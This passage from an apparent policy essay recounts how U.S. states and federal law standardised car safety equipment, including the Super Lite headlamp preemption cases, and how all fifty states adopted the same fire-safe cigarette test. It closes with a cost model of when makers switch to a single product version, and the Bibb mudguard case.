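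The effect on the cars was large. About 86% of Wisconsin cars from the 1962 and 1963 model years had belts, compared with 23% of out-of-state cars of the same age and 12–14% of cars from 1958 to 1961. Owners from other states may have differed in other ways, but hardly enough to explain a gap that wide. However, only about a quarter of the people in the new Wisconsin cars wore belts.

Other states followed quickly. In 1963 the trade magazine Automotive Fleet counted fifteen states and the District of Columbia with laws requiring belts in new cars. Mississippi and Virginia started with 1963 models, ten states from Georgia to Washington were to start with 1964 models, and Michigan and New York with 1965 models. A dozen more legislatures were considering bills.

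About twenty states also regulated the quality of the belts on sale, and most of them followed SAE's standards and test procedures. Buyers could not easily judge a belt's strength by eye. Technicians at Robert W. Hunt Laboratories, a leading belt tester, admitted that they had judged a new belt very good on inspection, and then every sample failed at under 3,000 pounds of force. At the time, SAE was raising the required strength of the webbing from 4,000 pounds to 5,000, in its sixth revision of the standard since 1954. A state that accepted "SAE belts" therefore also had to know which version of the standard it meant.

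Relying on one outside committee also had a drawback. Until that revision, SAE had no specification for shoulder harnesses, which were popular in Europe, and no state had a standard for them either. In California, the lack of a standard kept them off the market.

Car makers responded to the state laws by putting anchor points for front belts in every car from the 1962 model year. Factories could then keep building one car, and dealers in states such as Wisconsin and Virginia could bolt in the belts. Studebaker fitted belts to all its new cars and removed them for buyers who objected, though almost nobody did. Chevrolet and Ford were fitting them at the factory to about 20% of their standard-sized cars, and American Motors had gone from 3% in 1961 to 20%. Industry sources told Automotive Fleet that belts might become standard equipment on all Detroit cars within the year. The fifteen state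 mandates were surely part of the reason, although the sources also mentioned the bad publicity that makers were getting for selling speed and horsepower.

At the end of 1963, Congress required seat belts sold in interstate commerce to meet federal standards, but it let the states decide whether cars had to have them.

### A commission of the states

Some states were meanwhile trying to set up a permanent way to agree on equipment rules through an interstate compact, an agreement that each member's legislature enacts in substantially the same words. Congress had allowed compacts on traffic safety in 1958, and the Vehicle Equipment Safety Compact would take effect once six states had passed it. North Carolina joined in 1963 and New Jersey in 1964. Both states' codes still contain the text (NC General Statutes, *Vehicle Equipment Safety Compact*; New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Vehicular equipment*,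 2023).

The compact created a Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, with one commissioner and one vote for each state. Before it could issue a rule on any part of a vehicle that affected safety, the Commission had to study the part and publish a report, then wait at least 60 days and hold a public hearing. A majority of all the commissioners could then issue a rule setting performance requirements, with "due regard" for what professional and technical associations recommended. No commissioner, employee or contractor could have a financial interest in making or selling vehicles, whereas SAE's committees worked by consensus with the manufacturers.

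A Commission rule was not law until a state adopted it. Each state promised only to give the rule "due consideration", but the compact also required the state's motor vehicle agency to adopt it within six months unless the agency found, after a public hearing, that public safety required something different. An agency that declined had to give reasons that a court could review.

The compact does not explain why it stops short of binding rules, but one likely reason is that many state courts, like Kansas's in the wiring case, would not let a legislature adopt an outside body's future rules. The drafters accommodated those states by letting any member require its legislature's approval first. North Carolina did so, and no Commission rule takes effect there until the General Assembly passes an act. The legislature could therefore reject a rule by doing nothing, whereas in a state that left the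 decision to its motor vehicle agency, the agency had to hold a hearing to reject one.

### The 1966 Act, step by step

Road deaths rose from 37,965 in 1956 to 50,894 in 1966. Americans also drove almost 50% more, so the risk per mile fell slightly, but the total was alarming. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that cars were needlessly dangerous and that a federal agency should regulate their makers. The Senate Commerce Committee sharply criticized the existing arrangement, reporting that apart from a handful of state rules and the federal laws on seat belts and brake fluid, cars were subject only to SAE's voluntary standards. A single manufacturer could veto these standards, and consumers had no part in writing them.

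The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* passed both houses of Congress unanimously and took effect that September. It put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the standards, a job that soon moved to the new Department of Transportation. The Secretary had to issue initial standards "based upon existing safety standards" by 31 January 1967, less than five months later, and new and revised ones a year after that. The Senate had criticized SAE, but nobody could have written a full set of car standards from scratch by the first deadline, which the Secretary met. According to NHTSA, the lighting rule, Standard 108, essentially adopted SAE's existing performance levels. Its 54-inch limit on headlamp height came from state laws and industry standards.

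Each federal standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". It set a minimum level of performance and normally took effect between 180 days and a year after the Secretary issued it. After that, nobody could sell a new car that failed it. The penalty was up to $1,000 for each car, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations.

Congress chose self-certification for conformity assessment. The maker tests its own cars and attaches a permanent label to each one declaring that it meets every applicable standard. No federal official approves a car before it goes on sale, whereas state commissioners had been approving headlamps since before 1925. The government can inspect factories and records. NHTSA also buys some new cars from dealers each year, tests them, and can order a recall if one fails.

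Under the preemption clause, while a federal standard is in force, no state may have its own safety standard for the "same aspect of performance" unless the two are identical. If Congress had written such a clause for the portable heaters described earlier, a federal limit of 90 °C on the front grille would displace State B's limit of 80 °C. State B could still require a switch that cuts the power when the heater falls over, as long as no federal standard dealt with falls. The clause blocks state rules only on aspects of performance that a federal standard covers, and drafters of federal AI bills could copy or reject that design.

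Congress reached that wording in stages. The original bills would have barred all state regulation where a federal standard was in effect. The Senate then decided to let states keep identical standards so that they could enforce them over the whole life of a car, and the House added the words about the same aspect of performance. States could also set higher standards for the cars they bought for their own fleets. A maker that met every federal standard could still be sued over an unsafe design, because Congress provided that compliance did not excuse anyone from common-law liability.

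Each of the states' seat-belt and headlamp rules remained until a federal standard covered the same subject. Congress repealed its own 1963 seat-belt law but kept the standards made under it in force as part of the new system. It also required the Secretary to consult the states' Commission before issuing a standard.

### Chrysler's extra headlamp

The first big dispute over the clause concerned Super Lite, an optional lamp that Chrysler offered on some 1969 Dodge cars. It worked only with the low beams and threw a controlled rectangular beam down the road. Chrysler said this helped drivers on fast highways without the glare of high beams.

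Eight days before launching its Super Lite lamp in September 1968, Chrysler wrote to the National Highway Safety Bureau, NHTSA's forerunner. The Bureau's director, William Haddon, replied that federal law did not prohibit the lamp. Standard 108 listed the lamps that every car had to have, and its only line on extra lamps banned any lamp that "impairs the effectiveness of the required equipment". Based on Chrysler's papers and a short demonstration, Haddon did not think Super Lite did that. He added that "the various states may interpose restrictions as to this lamp."

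Three states objected to Super Lite. Vermont's officials told Chrysler that selling the cars without the state's approval would be illegal, New Hampshire warned dealers that the cars might not pass inspection, and New York told Chrysler that the lamp broke its vehicle code. Officials in Vermont and New York had driven with the lamp and found that it dazzled oncoming drivers on hilly, winding two-lane roads. It also gave off a blue glow that sometimes seemed to flash, and both states reserved blue lights for emergency vehicles. California's officials, however, regarded the lamp as an advance. Chrysler sued in all three objecting states, arguing that federal law had displaced their rules. It won before the federal trial judges in Vermont and New York but lost in New Hampshire.

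Chrysler's lawyers argued that the line on extra lamps was itself a federal standard for such lamps, and that Super Lite met it. The opening of Standard 108 gave its purpose as safe driving in darkness, so they argued that any state rule about lighting on new cars concerned the same aspect of performance. They also quoted the Senate committee's statement that standards should be "uniform throughout the country". They warned that if states could forbid whatever federal law did not require, makers would treat the federal minimum as a maximum and stop improving their cars.

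In *Chrysler Corporation v. Rhodes* (1969), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled for New Hampshire because, in its view, Standard 108 did not cover Super Lite. The court reasoned that a general ban on harmful extras did not approve every harmless one, and that a statement of purpose could not serve as a standard because it contained nothing measurable. It said Chrysler's reading would create a "no man's land" of equipment that federal officials had not yet regulated and states no longer could. The court conceded that makers might treat the federal minimum as a maximum to avoid dealing with the states. But they could also apply for state approval, which Chrysler had refused to do in New Hampshire, or ask the federal agency to extend its standard.

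The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Chrysler Corporation v. Tofany* (1969), reversed the Vermont and New York decisions a little over four months later. Federal law displaces a state rule, the court held, only if three things are true together:

1. A federal standard in force covers the item of equipment.
2. The state's rule for that item is not identical to the federal standard.
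3. The two rules apply to the same aspect of the item's performance.

All three judges accepted this test but split over how to apply the last part. Chief Judge Lumbard, for the majority, disagreed with the First Circuit and found that Standard 108 did cover Super Lite, but only to the extent that the extra lamp physically blocked the required lamps or interfered with their wiring. The states objected to Super Lite's effect on other drivers, which was a different aspect of performance.

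The majority deliberately read the clause narrowly. Federal officials did not approve equipment before sale and had fewer than ten people to inspect vehicles nationwide. A new federal standard would normally take at least 180 days to come into force, while state officials had tested Super Lite and acted within weeks. Congress had declared that the Act's purpose was to reduce accidents, and Lumbard treated uniformity as secondary to that. He reasoned that if Congress had cared most about uniformity, it would not have let every government demand stricter standards for its own fleet. The federal government agreed with the states. Its lawyers had already told Vermont, in a letter that NHTSA has published, that Standard 108 did not cover the aspect of performance at issue. Officials had also told car makers much the same at a 1967 meeting, which four people from Chrysler attended.

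Judge Friendly agreed that the states should win but rejected almost all of this reasoning. He argued that Congress had used about the strongest wording available to ban every state standard that was not identical to the federal one. In his view, Congress knew that conditions differed between states such as Vermont and Kansas, and had decided that one national market for cars was worth the loss of rules suited to local conditions. He also thought it strange to judge the "effectiveness" of a low beam without considering the oncoming driver, since a low beam exists to avoid glare. The SAE document that Standard 108 incorporated capped the light at set points in the beam, for example at 2,000 candlepower for a point one degree left and half a degree down. If a car's low beams were already at that cap, adding Super Lite would very likely exceed it.

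Friendly thought glare was a federal matter, and states could object to it only by applying the federal measure. They could do so before a car went on sale, which in his view closed the gap that worried his colleagues. But Standard 108 had no test for colour, so Vermont and New York were free to object to the blue glow.

| Who decided | Did Standard 108 cover Super Lite? | Could a state object to glare? | Could a state object to the blue glow? |
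|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judges in Vermont and New York | Yes, fully | No | No |
| First Circuit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second Circuit majority | Only if it obstructed or interfered with the required lamps | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Friendly | Yes, including glare | Only by applying the federal limits | Yes |

Friendly's reading fits the text better, at least on glare, since SAE defined the low beam by its effect on oncoming drivers. The majority had a practical answer. Courts had produced several different opinions about one lamp, so an official faced with the next new device could not easily tell where an "aspect of performance" ended, and might hesitate to act. None of the judges decided whether Super Lite was dangerous, and there was little evidence on the question. Haddon later testified that the Bureau had perhaps leaned "further than the evidence justified" in its letter to Chrysler, and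 that the lamp might interfere with the others after all. He offered to explain further, but no lawyer asked him to.

### What the states kept

The Super Lite rulings left states free to act where federal officials had written nothing specific, but that freedom shrank as the agency wrote more standards. This soon affected V-1, a tyre regulation that the states' Commission had issued and some states enforced. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to the Rubber Manufacturers Association, Schneider (1972) explained that a federal tyre standard now invalidated any state law requiring passenger-car tyres to meet V-1 or carry its symbol, except for tyres that a state bought for itself.

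Since 1968 NHTSA had required every passenger car to have a unique identification number, and in 1979 it set the format at 17 characters in four groups. The Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, which the states had created to write uniform equipment rules, challenged the new standard in court with two Maryland agencies. They argued that it had little to do with safety, that the evidence for it was inadequate and that it invaded the states' sovereignty. In *Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected every claim in a short opinion. It reasoned that standard numbers would help with accident statistics, recalls and tracing stolen cars, which crash far more often than others, and called the case "a proper instance of federal preemption".

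NHTSA also opposed attempts to extend the Super Lite rulings. When California's attorney general relied on the Second Circuit's narrow reading to defend a state lighting rule, NHTSA replied that this was an "erroneous view of the Federal law". A federal standard covered that aspect of performance, so the state's rule had to be identical to it.

In 1977 Oregon's legislature tried to loosen the headlamp rules by accepting lamps that met a United Nations agreement instead of the federal standard. Such lamps did not have to be sealed beams, and they could exceed 75,000 candlepower, the federal limit for nearly all headlamps. In a letter to the governor, NHTSA declared that part of the law void and warned that anyone in Oregon who sold the lamps could face penalties of up to $800,000. Oregon could still regulate fog lamps, which Standard 108 did not cover. NHTSA claimed that courts had "invariably"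 upheld the Act's preemptive effect, but the two Super Lite decisions it cited were the Second Circuit's ruling for the states and the Vermont ruling that the Second Circuit had reversed.

From 1968, a maker that wanted a new shape of headlamp had to persuade one federal agency instead of the states. NHTSA later acknowledged that for many years Standard 108 allowed only sealed beams with "rigidly specified" dimensions. The agency amended the standard in 1983 to permit lamps with replaceable bulbs. Berndt (1984), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, explained that the change was meant to give makers more flexibility in designing the front of the car. The criticism that the sealed-beam agreement froze design is therefore fair, and federal law prolonged the freeze for fifteen years.

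It is less clear that drivers saw worse because of it. Mortimer's *Headlamp Performance Factors Affecting the Visibility of Older Drivers in Night Driving* reviewed tests of American and European low beams. The American beam put about twice as much light into the eyes of oncoming drivers, but it lit the lane ahead and the right side of the road better. The European beam was slightly better on the left, and under ideal conditions the differences were generally small. Mortimer warned that although rules based only on performance could encourage better lamps, makers might instead use the new freedom to improve styling and aerodynamics at the expense of visibility.

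Incorporating SAE's documents made Standard 108 harder to use over time. By 1997 it filled 73 pages, by far the longest of the federal car standards, and many of the SAE editions it named were out of print. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (1998) reported about 150 letters a year from people asking what the rule meant. The agency proposed rewriting the headlamp sections so that, ideally, the standard itself would contain the performance requirements and the industry's documents would supply only the details of the test method.

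## How fifty states adopted the same cigarette fire test

Congress made car equipment standards uniform by federal law but never set a fire standard for cigarettes. The states adopted one themselves, and by July 2011 all fifty required cigarettes to pass the same laboratory test with the same limit.

A cigarette dropped on a bed or sofa can smoulder for hours before the furniture catches fire. Home fires started by smoking materials killed 2,144 Americans in 1981, according to US Fire Administration figures in a news report archived by Papers Past.

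### Failed bills

Inventors had been patenting less dangerous cigarettes since 1854. In 1929 Edith Nourse Rogers, a member of Congress, sponsored a bill directing the Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that tested headlamps, to develop one. The cigarette appeared in 1932, but tobacco companies never fully adopted it, according to *Where There is Smoke…There Doesn’t Have to be Fire*, a case study from the American National Standards Institute.

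Attempts to require cigarettes that are less likely to start fires began in 1974, according to *Impact of reduced ignition propensity cigarette regulation on consumer smoking behavior*. In 1979 Representative Joe Moakley and Senator Alan Cranston introduced a bill requiring cigarettes to go out within five minutes if nobody was smoking them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, would have written the standard. It needed a new law to do so because it had no authority over cigarettes, according to a history by CPSC staff.

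Congress turned the bill into a feasibility study and passed it in 1984. In 1987 the study's overseers reported that a less fire-prone cigarette was feasible. Moakley then tried again for a mandatory standard, while two members from Virginia, a tobacco state, proposed more research. The Fire Safe Cigarette Act of 1990 dropped the mandate but ordered the government to develop a standard test of how easily a cigarette starts a fire. By 1993 the test existed, and the CPSC asked Congress to find a more suitable agency to set a limit. Moakley's 1994 bill got a subcommittee hearing and the 1998 bill got no further than a subcommittee, according to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to H.R.1130 in Other Congresses*. A 1999 bill also failed.

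State bills fared no better. In 1987 a California senator proposed fines of $1,000 a day for selling cigarettes that did not meet a fire standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Would Bar Cigarettes That Aren't 'Fire-Safe'*. In Minnesota, a tobacco industry lawyer told legislators that a rushed law might make cigarettes more dangerous, and mentioned patents for putting asbestos in them. The Minnesota bill died. The Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco lobby crushes fire safety measure* gives an angry account of the hearing.

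### How the test works

The 1990 Act gave the measurement work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards. Richard Gann, a fire researcher there, led a team that developed two tests. In one, a technician laid a lit cigarette on a piece of imitation furniture, made of cotton fabric over foam, and watched whether the furniture began to smoulder. In the other, the technician laid the cigarette on sheets of filter paper, which can't smoulder but draw heat out of the cigarette, so one that burns weakly goes out before the end.

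Three government laboratories, five from the cigarette industry and one private laboratory tried both methods in 1993. *Robustness of Measuring the Ignition Strength of Cigarettes with ASTM Method E2187-02b* (Gann and Guthrie, 2003) uses these trials and later NIST tests to compare the two methods on twelve kinds of cigarette. The results matched closely in tests using three sheets of paper (a correlation of 0.98) or ten (0.93), but much less well in tests using fifteen (0.55).

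In 1995 a committee of ASTM International, a private standards organisation, began turning the imitation furniture test into a published standard, but by then manufacturers had stopped making the fabrics it used. Legislators were drafting bills that needed a written method, so the committee switched to filter paper. Cigarette companies sat on the committee and helped develop the text. ASTM published the standard in 2002 as E2187.

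ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Measuring the Ignition Strength of Cigarettes* (2004) gives the procedure:

1. The technician keeps the cigarettes for at least 24 hours in air at about 23 °C and 55% humidity, and marks each one 5 and 15 millimetres from the end.
2. The technician lights a cigarette, lets it burn to the first mark, and puts it in a holder inside a clear plastic box with a chimney.
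3. When the cigarette has burned to the second mark, the technician gently lays it on the filter paper with its ash still attached. A metal ring holds the paper flat, and two pins stop the cigarette from rolling.
4. The technician watches without touching it. If the burning reaches the paper that covers the filter, that is a full-length burn.
5. The technician repeats this with 40 cigarettes. The result is the fraction that burned their full length.

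If the ash falls off before the cigarette reaches the paper, the attempt doesn't count. The method allows three, ten or fifteen sheets of paper and sets no pass mark.

Small details of the test affected its results. One draft of the procedure accidentally cut the thickness of the metal ring from 6.2 millimetres to 3. Kidde-Fenwal, a private laboratory hired by New York, built its rings to that draft, and some of its results differed from NIST's by more than expected. NIST checked the ring and a batch of unusually light filter paper. On normal paper, 46% of one kind of cigarette burned their full length with the thin ring and 71% with the thick one. On the light paper, the figure was 79% with either ring. Each figure came from only 24 cigarettes, so chance accounts for some of the gap. In December 2002, ASTM restored the thick ring and set limits on the paper's weight. Using the corrected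 procedure, NIST, Kidde-Fenwal and a Canadian government laboratory tested another kind of cigarette on ten sheets of filter paper and found that 21%, 22% and 25% burned their full length.

### Ten burns out of forty

New York was the first state to turn the method into a rule. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations require ten sheets of paper (*Test method*) and allow no more than 25% of the cigarettes in a test to burn their full length (*Performance standard*), which is ten in a test of 40.

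The test samples only 40 cigarettes, so a good design can fail or a bad one pass by chance. The true burn rate, p, is the share that would burn their full length if a laboratory could test millions. The chance of exactly k full-length burns in 40 is C(40, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k), where C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k cigarettes from 40. The chance of failing is the sum of these probabilities from k = 11 to k = 40.

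| True burn rate | Average burns in a test of 40 | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0.15% |
| 15% | 6 | 3% |
| 25% | 10 | 42% |
| 35% | 14 | 88% |

A cigarette whose true rate of full-length burns is exactly at the limit fails the test 42% of the time, and one with a true rate of 35%, well over the limit, still passes 12% of the time. The three laboratories ran 14 tests of 40 cigarettes each on the same kind of cigarette, and 127 of the 560, or about 23%, burned their full length. The number in each test ranged from 5 to 13, and four of the 14 tests were over the limit, which is about what the formula gives for a true rate of 23%.

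This error does little harm because everybody can calculate it in advance. A cautious maker designs for a burn rate well below 25%. At 10%, the average that researchers later found in New York's shops, it will fail about one test in 700. A regulator can also distinguish chance from poor laboratory work. Under ASTM's published error limits, two tests near the pass mark should usually agree to within 18 to 20 percentage points at one laboratory, and to within 21 to 24 between two laboratories. Rhode Island's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Standards for cigarette fire safety*, caps the single-laboratory difference at 0.19, or 19 percentage points. For a cigarette at the limit, chance alone gives 1.96 × √2 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40), which is also 0.19, so a laboratory that exceeds the cap is probably adding errors of its own.

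A maker could still exploit the sampling error by testing repeatedly. A cigarette with a true burn rate of 35% has a 48% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The state laws discourage this by requiring makers to keep reports of all their tests for three years and provide them on request. Using more cigarettes in each test would also help. With 160 cigarettes and a limit of 40 burns, the same cigarette would fail more than 99% of the time, though one with a true burn rate of 25%, exactly at the limit, would still fail nearly half the time.

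### New York's delays

New York's legislature passed its law in 2000, and Governor George Pataki signed it after vetoing an earlier bill, according to Newsday's *'Fire-safe' cigarette law takes effect*. The statute, published as the New York State Senate's *Fire safety standards for cigarettes* (2014), told the state's Office of Fire Prevention and Control to write a standard within two years, after considering whether the redesigned cigarettes might be more harmful to smoke. Manufacturers would then have at most 180 days to comply. The statute itself does not contain the 25% limit.

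The office missed its January 2003 deadline. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New York Should Meet December 31 Deadline To Issue Fire Safety Standard* (2003) blamed tobacco companies for trying to obstruct and weaken the rules. Newsday also reported bureaucratic problems and the industry's concern that the technology wasn't ready. The state adopted the rules on 31 December 2003, and they took effect 180 days later, on 28 June 2004.

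In New York, makers certify their own cigarettes, but an accredited laboratory, which the maker may own, must do the testing. Makers must retest after any change that could affect the result, and print "FSC", for Fire Standards Compliant, on each pack. The penalty for a knowingly false certification is between $75,000 and $250,000. If investigators suspect that a certified brand started a fire, the state must test that brand itself, unless it has done so in the past three months.

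Philip Morris, the cigarette maker, said it would comply but that a uniform national law would be better. A 2002 bill named after the late Moakley would have set a federal standard and let states adopt stricter ones, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Two rival House bills that year would have overridden New York's rules. In *Stearns-Towns Fire Safe Cigarette*, the Campaign alleged that Philip Morris had asked its allies to introduce them. The Campaign opposes the tobacco industry, so its account of the motive may be one-sided. Congress passed none of these bills.

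### How the copies spread

California wrote New York's regulation into its own statute, according to findings the North Carolina General Assembly later enacted. In March 2006 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes fire codes, set up the Coalition for Fire-Safe Cigarettes, which brought together firefighters, doctors, consumer groups and disability advocates. The states worked from a model bill based on New York's and meant to keep the rules uniform, according to Fraizer, writing in a journal for emergency dispatchers. By June 2007 more than a dozen states had passed versions, including Kentucky, a major tobacco producer, according to Claims Journal's *N.C. House Panel OKs Standard for ‘Fire-Safe’ Cigarettes* (2007).

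The effective dates listed by Yau and Marshall (2014), in *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*, show how quickly the rest followed:

| Year | State laws taking effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | 1 |
| 2005 | 0 | 1 |
| 2006 | 1 | 2 |
| 2007 | 3 | 5 |
| 2008 | 12 | 17 |
| 2009 | 15 | 32 |
| 2010 | 15 | 47 |
| 2011 | 3 | 50 |

Some states copied more than the number in New York's standard. Rhode Island's law requires officials to implement it in line with "the implementation and substance" of New York's standards. If a cigarette doesn't suit the usual test and another state with the same standard has approved an alternative, Rhode Island must normally accept that alternative too, which is a form of reciprocity. The Iowa Legislature similarly treated any pack marking approved in New York as approved in Iowa. A manufacturer that had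 met New York's requirements therefore had little left to do in other states.

As more states joined, selling two kinds of cigarette made less sense. In 2007, CPSC staff learned that makers were phasing out cigarettes that did not meet the state laws (CPSC, 2013). R.J. Reynolds promised to convert all its brands by the end of 2009, and Liggett planned to start converting its domestic brands that January. By then, states that passed the law were mostly requiring what their shops already sold. Wyoming's governor signed the last of the laws in March 2010, and it took effect in July 2011, according to ASTM International's *ASTM Fire Safety Performance Standard Provides Basis for Safety Testing* (2010).

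The states have kept this uniformity partly by not updating the test. In 2024 New York's regulation still specified the December 2002 edition, with some modifications, while Rhode Island's law specifies the 2004 edition. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Measuring the Ignition Strength of Cigarettes* (2020) uses four paper substrates where the 2004 edition used three. Rhode Island's officials may adopt a newer edition only if it doesn't change the percentage of full-length burns for any tested cigarette. This keeps old results valid but prevents the state from adopting a better test that would give different results.

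### What the laws changed

The laws changed how cigarettes burned. *Effect of the New York State cigarette fire safety standard*, by Connolly, Alpert and colleagues, compared brands bought in New York with those bought in California and Massachusetts before those states had such laws. On average, 10.0% of the New York cigarettes burned their full length, compared with 99.8% of the others. Makers had added thin bands of less porous paper that limit the air reaching the burning tip.

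The same study tested the industry's objections. New York's rule did not appear to hurt sales, prices or the choice of brands. Levels of most of the smoke chemicals measured were similar, although tar, carbon monoxide and two other compounds were slightly higher on average. An anti-smoking foundation paid for the research, but the gap in burn rates is far too large for the funding to matter.

The effect on deaths is much less certain. The most quoted figure is a projection from a National Fire Protection Association study that NIST publicised in 2012, when the last state law was less than a year old. The study forecast that nationwide adoption would cut deaths from smoking-related fires to 30% below their 2003 level, saving about 200 lives a year. These deaths did fall by about 30% between 2003 and 2011, but fire deaths from other causes were falling too. *Fire safety of fire-safe cigarettes*,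 a Dutch review (Kobes, 2017), cites a later analysis in which smoking accounted for about a quarter of home fire deaths both before and after the laws.

Yau and Marshall compared home fire death rates before and after each state's law, using data on 29,726 deaths between 2000 and 2010. After adjusting for age, sex, race, ethnicity and state, they found a 19% drop in all home fire deaths. That is implausibly large, because smoking caused about 23% of these deaths and the laws would have had to prevent roughly four out of five of those caused by smoking. The model did not adjust for the year, so the estimate probably includes part of a long national decline. Yau and Marshall warned that they could not prove that the laws caused the drop.

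Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson (2017), in *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe*, used a stronger design, difference-in-differences. It compares the change in states that had just adopted the law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't, so national trends cancel out. Using data from 1999 to 2014, they found no statistically significant effect on total fire deaths, home fire deaths or the number of cigarette fires. Deaths from cigarette fires fell in some versions of the analysis, but the effect disappeared when they allowed each state its own trend. It would also be odd for the laws to cut deaths without cutting fires, since the new cigarettes are supposed to prevent fires from starting.

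This doesn't prove the laws failed. If they cut smoking-related deaths by the projected 30%, total home fire deaths would fall by only about 7%, because smoking causes less than a quarter of them. Bonander and colleagues estimated drops of around 5% in total fire deaths, which they could not distinguish from zero. Fire departments had also left the cause blank for 54% of fatal fires. Smokers in late-adopting states were probably buying the new cigarettes before their states' laws took effect, which would hide some of the benefit, although a comparison of early and late adopters found no sign of this. Another study, *The impact of state fire safe cigarette policies on fire fatalities*, did find significant reductions in both deaths and fires after controlling for social, economic and housing conditions.

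Experiments on bedding and upholstery give more reason for doubt. CPSC staff tested old and new versions of the same brands on mattresses and mattress pads. The new versions performed differently, but full-length burns did not fall as much as the staff had expected, and results on filter paper did not reliably predict results on bedding. In a Swedish experiment that Kobes describes, 68% of approved cigarettes burned their full length on upholstery, though they burned for 13 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the older type. The ASTM method could not have revealed this problem because it defines ignition strength by the test itself. Its published error limits measure how closely laboratories agree with one another, not how well filter paper predicts what happens on furniture.

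The federal government has been cautious about relying on the new cigarettes. Its mattress test used an unfiltered Pall Mall as the ignition source, and in January 2008 CPSC staff learned that R.J. Reynolds would stop making the old version the next month. In 2010 the agency proposed replacing it with a special reference cigarette rather than a new-style one, because the fire-safety gains from the new type were "uncertain" and using one could weaken the mattress standard, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CPSC Proposes New Cigarette for Mattress Testing* (2010).

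## When states settle on one rule and when they do not

Cigarette makers began phasing out their old designs when fire-safety laws had taken effect in only five states. Making two versions of a product costs money, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out when one version is cheaper.

### What a second version costs

Suppose some states adopt a strict rule for portable heaters and the rest set no limit, so that a strict heater is lawful everywhere. The maker can sell the strict heater to everybody or keep making an ordinary one for the other states. Let F be the cost of setting up the separate version, including tooling, testing and separate stock. Let v be the extra cost of building one strict heater, and q the number of heaters sold outside the strict states. A maker that sells the strict version everywhere spends v more than the law requires on each of those q heaters. One version is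 therefore cheaper when

v × q < F

Suppose a second version costs $20 million (F) and meeting the strict rule adds $5 to the cost of each heater (v). If the maker sells 3 million heaters outside the strict states, building those to the strict rule costs an extra $15 million, so selling one strict model everywhere saves $5 million. If it sells 6 million there, the extra cost is $30 million, so making a second version saves $10 million. The two options cost the same at F divided by v, or 4 million heaters. F and q must cover the same period, so if q is a year's sales outside the strict states, F is the yearly cost of maintaining the second version.

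Each state that adopts the strict rule removes its own buyers from q, so one very large state can have the same effect as a dozen small ones. If the maker starts with 6 million heaters outside the strict states, and states with 2.5 million of those buyers adopt the rule, q falls to 3.5 million. The cost of strictness falls to $17.5 million, and the maker switches to selling only the strict heater. The remaining states then get the strict heater without passing a rule, as happened with cigarettes.

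Makers can lower F by designing a product so that a second version costs little to add. In the early 1960s car makers put seat-belt anchor points in every car and let dealers bolt in the belts where a state required them, which made the second version cheap. The tipping point also depends on what buyers will pay. If people outside the strict states would pay $2 more for a cooler heater, the maker's net cost of meeting the strict rule falls to $3 a heater, and the tipping point rises to about 6.7 million.

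A maker can also stop selling in the strict states. Suppose q is 3 million and the strict states buy another million heaters, on which the maker earns $12 each after paying for the stricter design. If the maker stays, it earns $12 million in those states, but staying costs it $15 million on the heaters it sells elsewhere, so it would do better to leave. If the strict states bought 2 million heaters, the maker would earn $24 million there and would stay.

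California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs is a less clear example because the law covers only some of the meat from each pig. Hord (2025), in written testimony to the House Agriculture Committee for the pork industry, pointed out that farmers have to recover the extra cost of the entire animal from the covered cuts. Rose (2024), in the Tennessee Law Review's online edition, argued that the national pork market practically forces "all or most hog farmers" to comply, wherever they sell. That is true only if F is very large, meaning that farms, packers and shops can't cheaply keep two kinds of pork apart.

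### When no version is lawful everywhere

The formula assumes that the strict version is lawful in every state. Illinois and Arkansas broke that assumption with their rules on truck mudguards.

Starting in 1957, Illinois required new trucks and trailers to have a rear mudguard that curved around the wheel. At least 45 states allowed the ordinary straight flap, and Arkansas required it, so a trailer equipped for Illinois was illegal in Arkansas, and vice versa. Trucking companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959).

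The curved guards cost $30 or more per vehicle, and the six trucking companies faced initial bills of $4,500 to $45,840 each. The Court said it would have upheld the law if cost had been the only problem, because earlier cases had let states make truckers replace their equipment. It would also have upheld the law if the only question had been whether curved guards were safer.

The Court objected to the delay and disruption that the Illinois rule would cause for trucks crossing the state line. A mechanic needed two to four hours to fit or remove a curved guard, so a trailer that entered Illinois and left again would lose four to eight hours. The guards were welded on, and a trailer full of explosives had to be unloaded before anyone could safely weld it. Truckers often passed whole trailers to one another to finish a journey, which made up over 60% of the business of five of the six companies.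 A company that drove into Illinois could not make its partners in other states fit curved guards. None of the six drove more than 7% of its miles in Illinois, yet the trial court found that they would have to fit the guards to all their trailers, because they could not predict which ones would go there.

Illinois argued that the curved mudguards it required on trucks kept debris off other drivers' windscreens. The trial court found that they had no advantage over straight flaps and created new dangers, because they trapped heat around the brakes and could fall off on the road. The Supreme Court struck down the law as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, but said that cases in which a nondiscriminatory safety rule imposes such a burden are "few in number."

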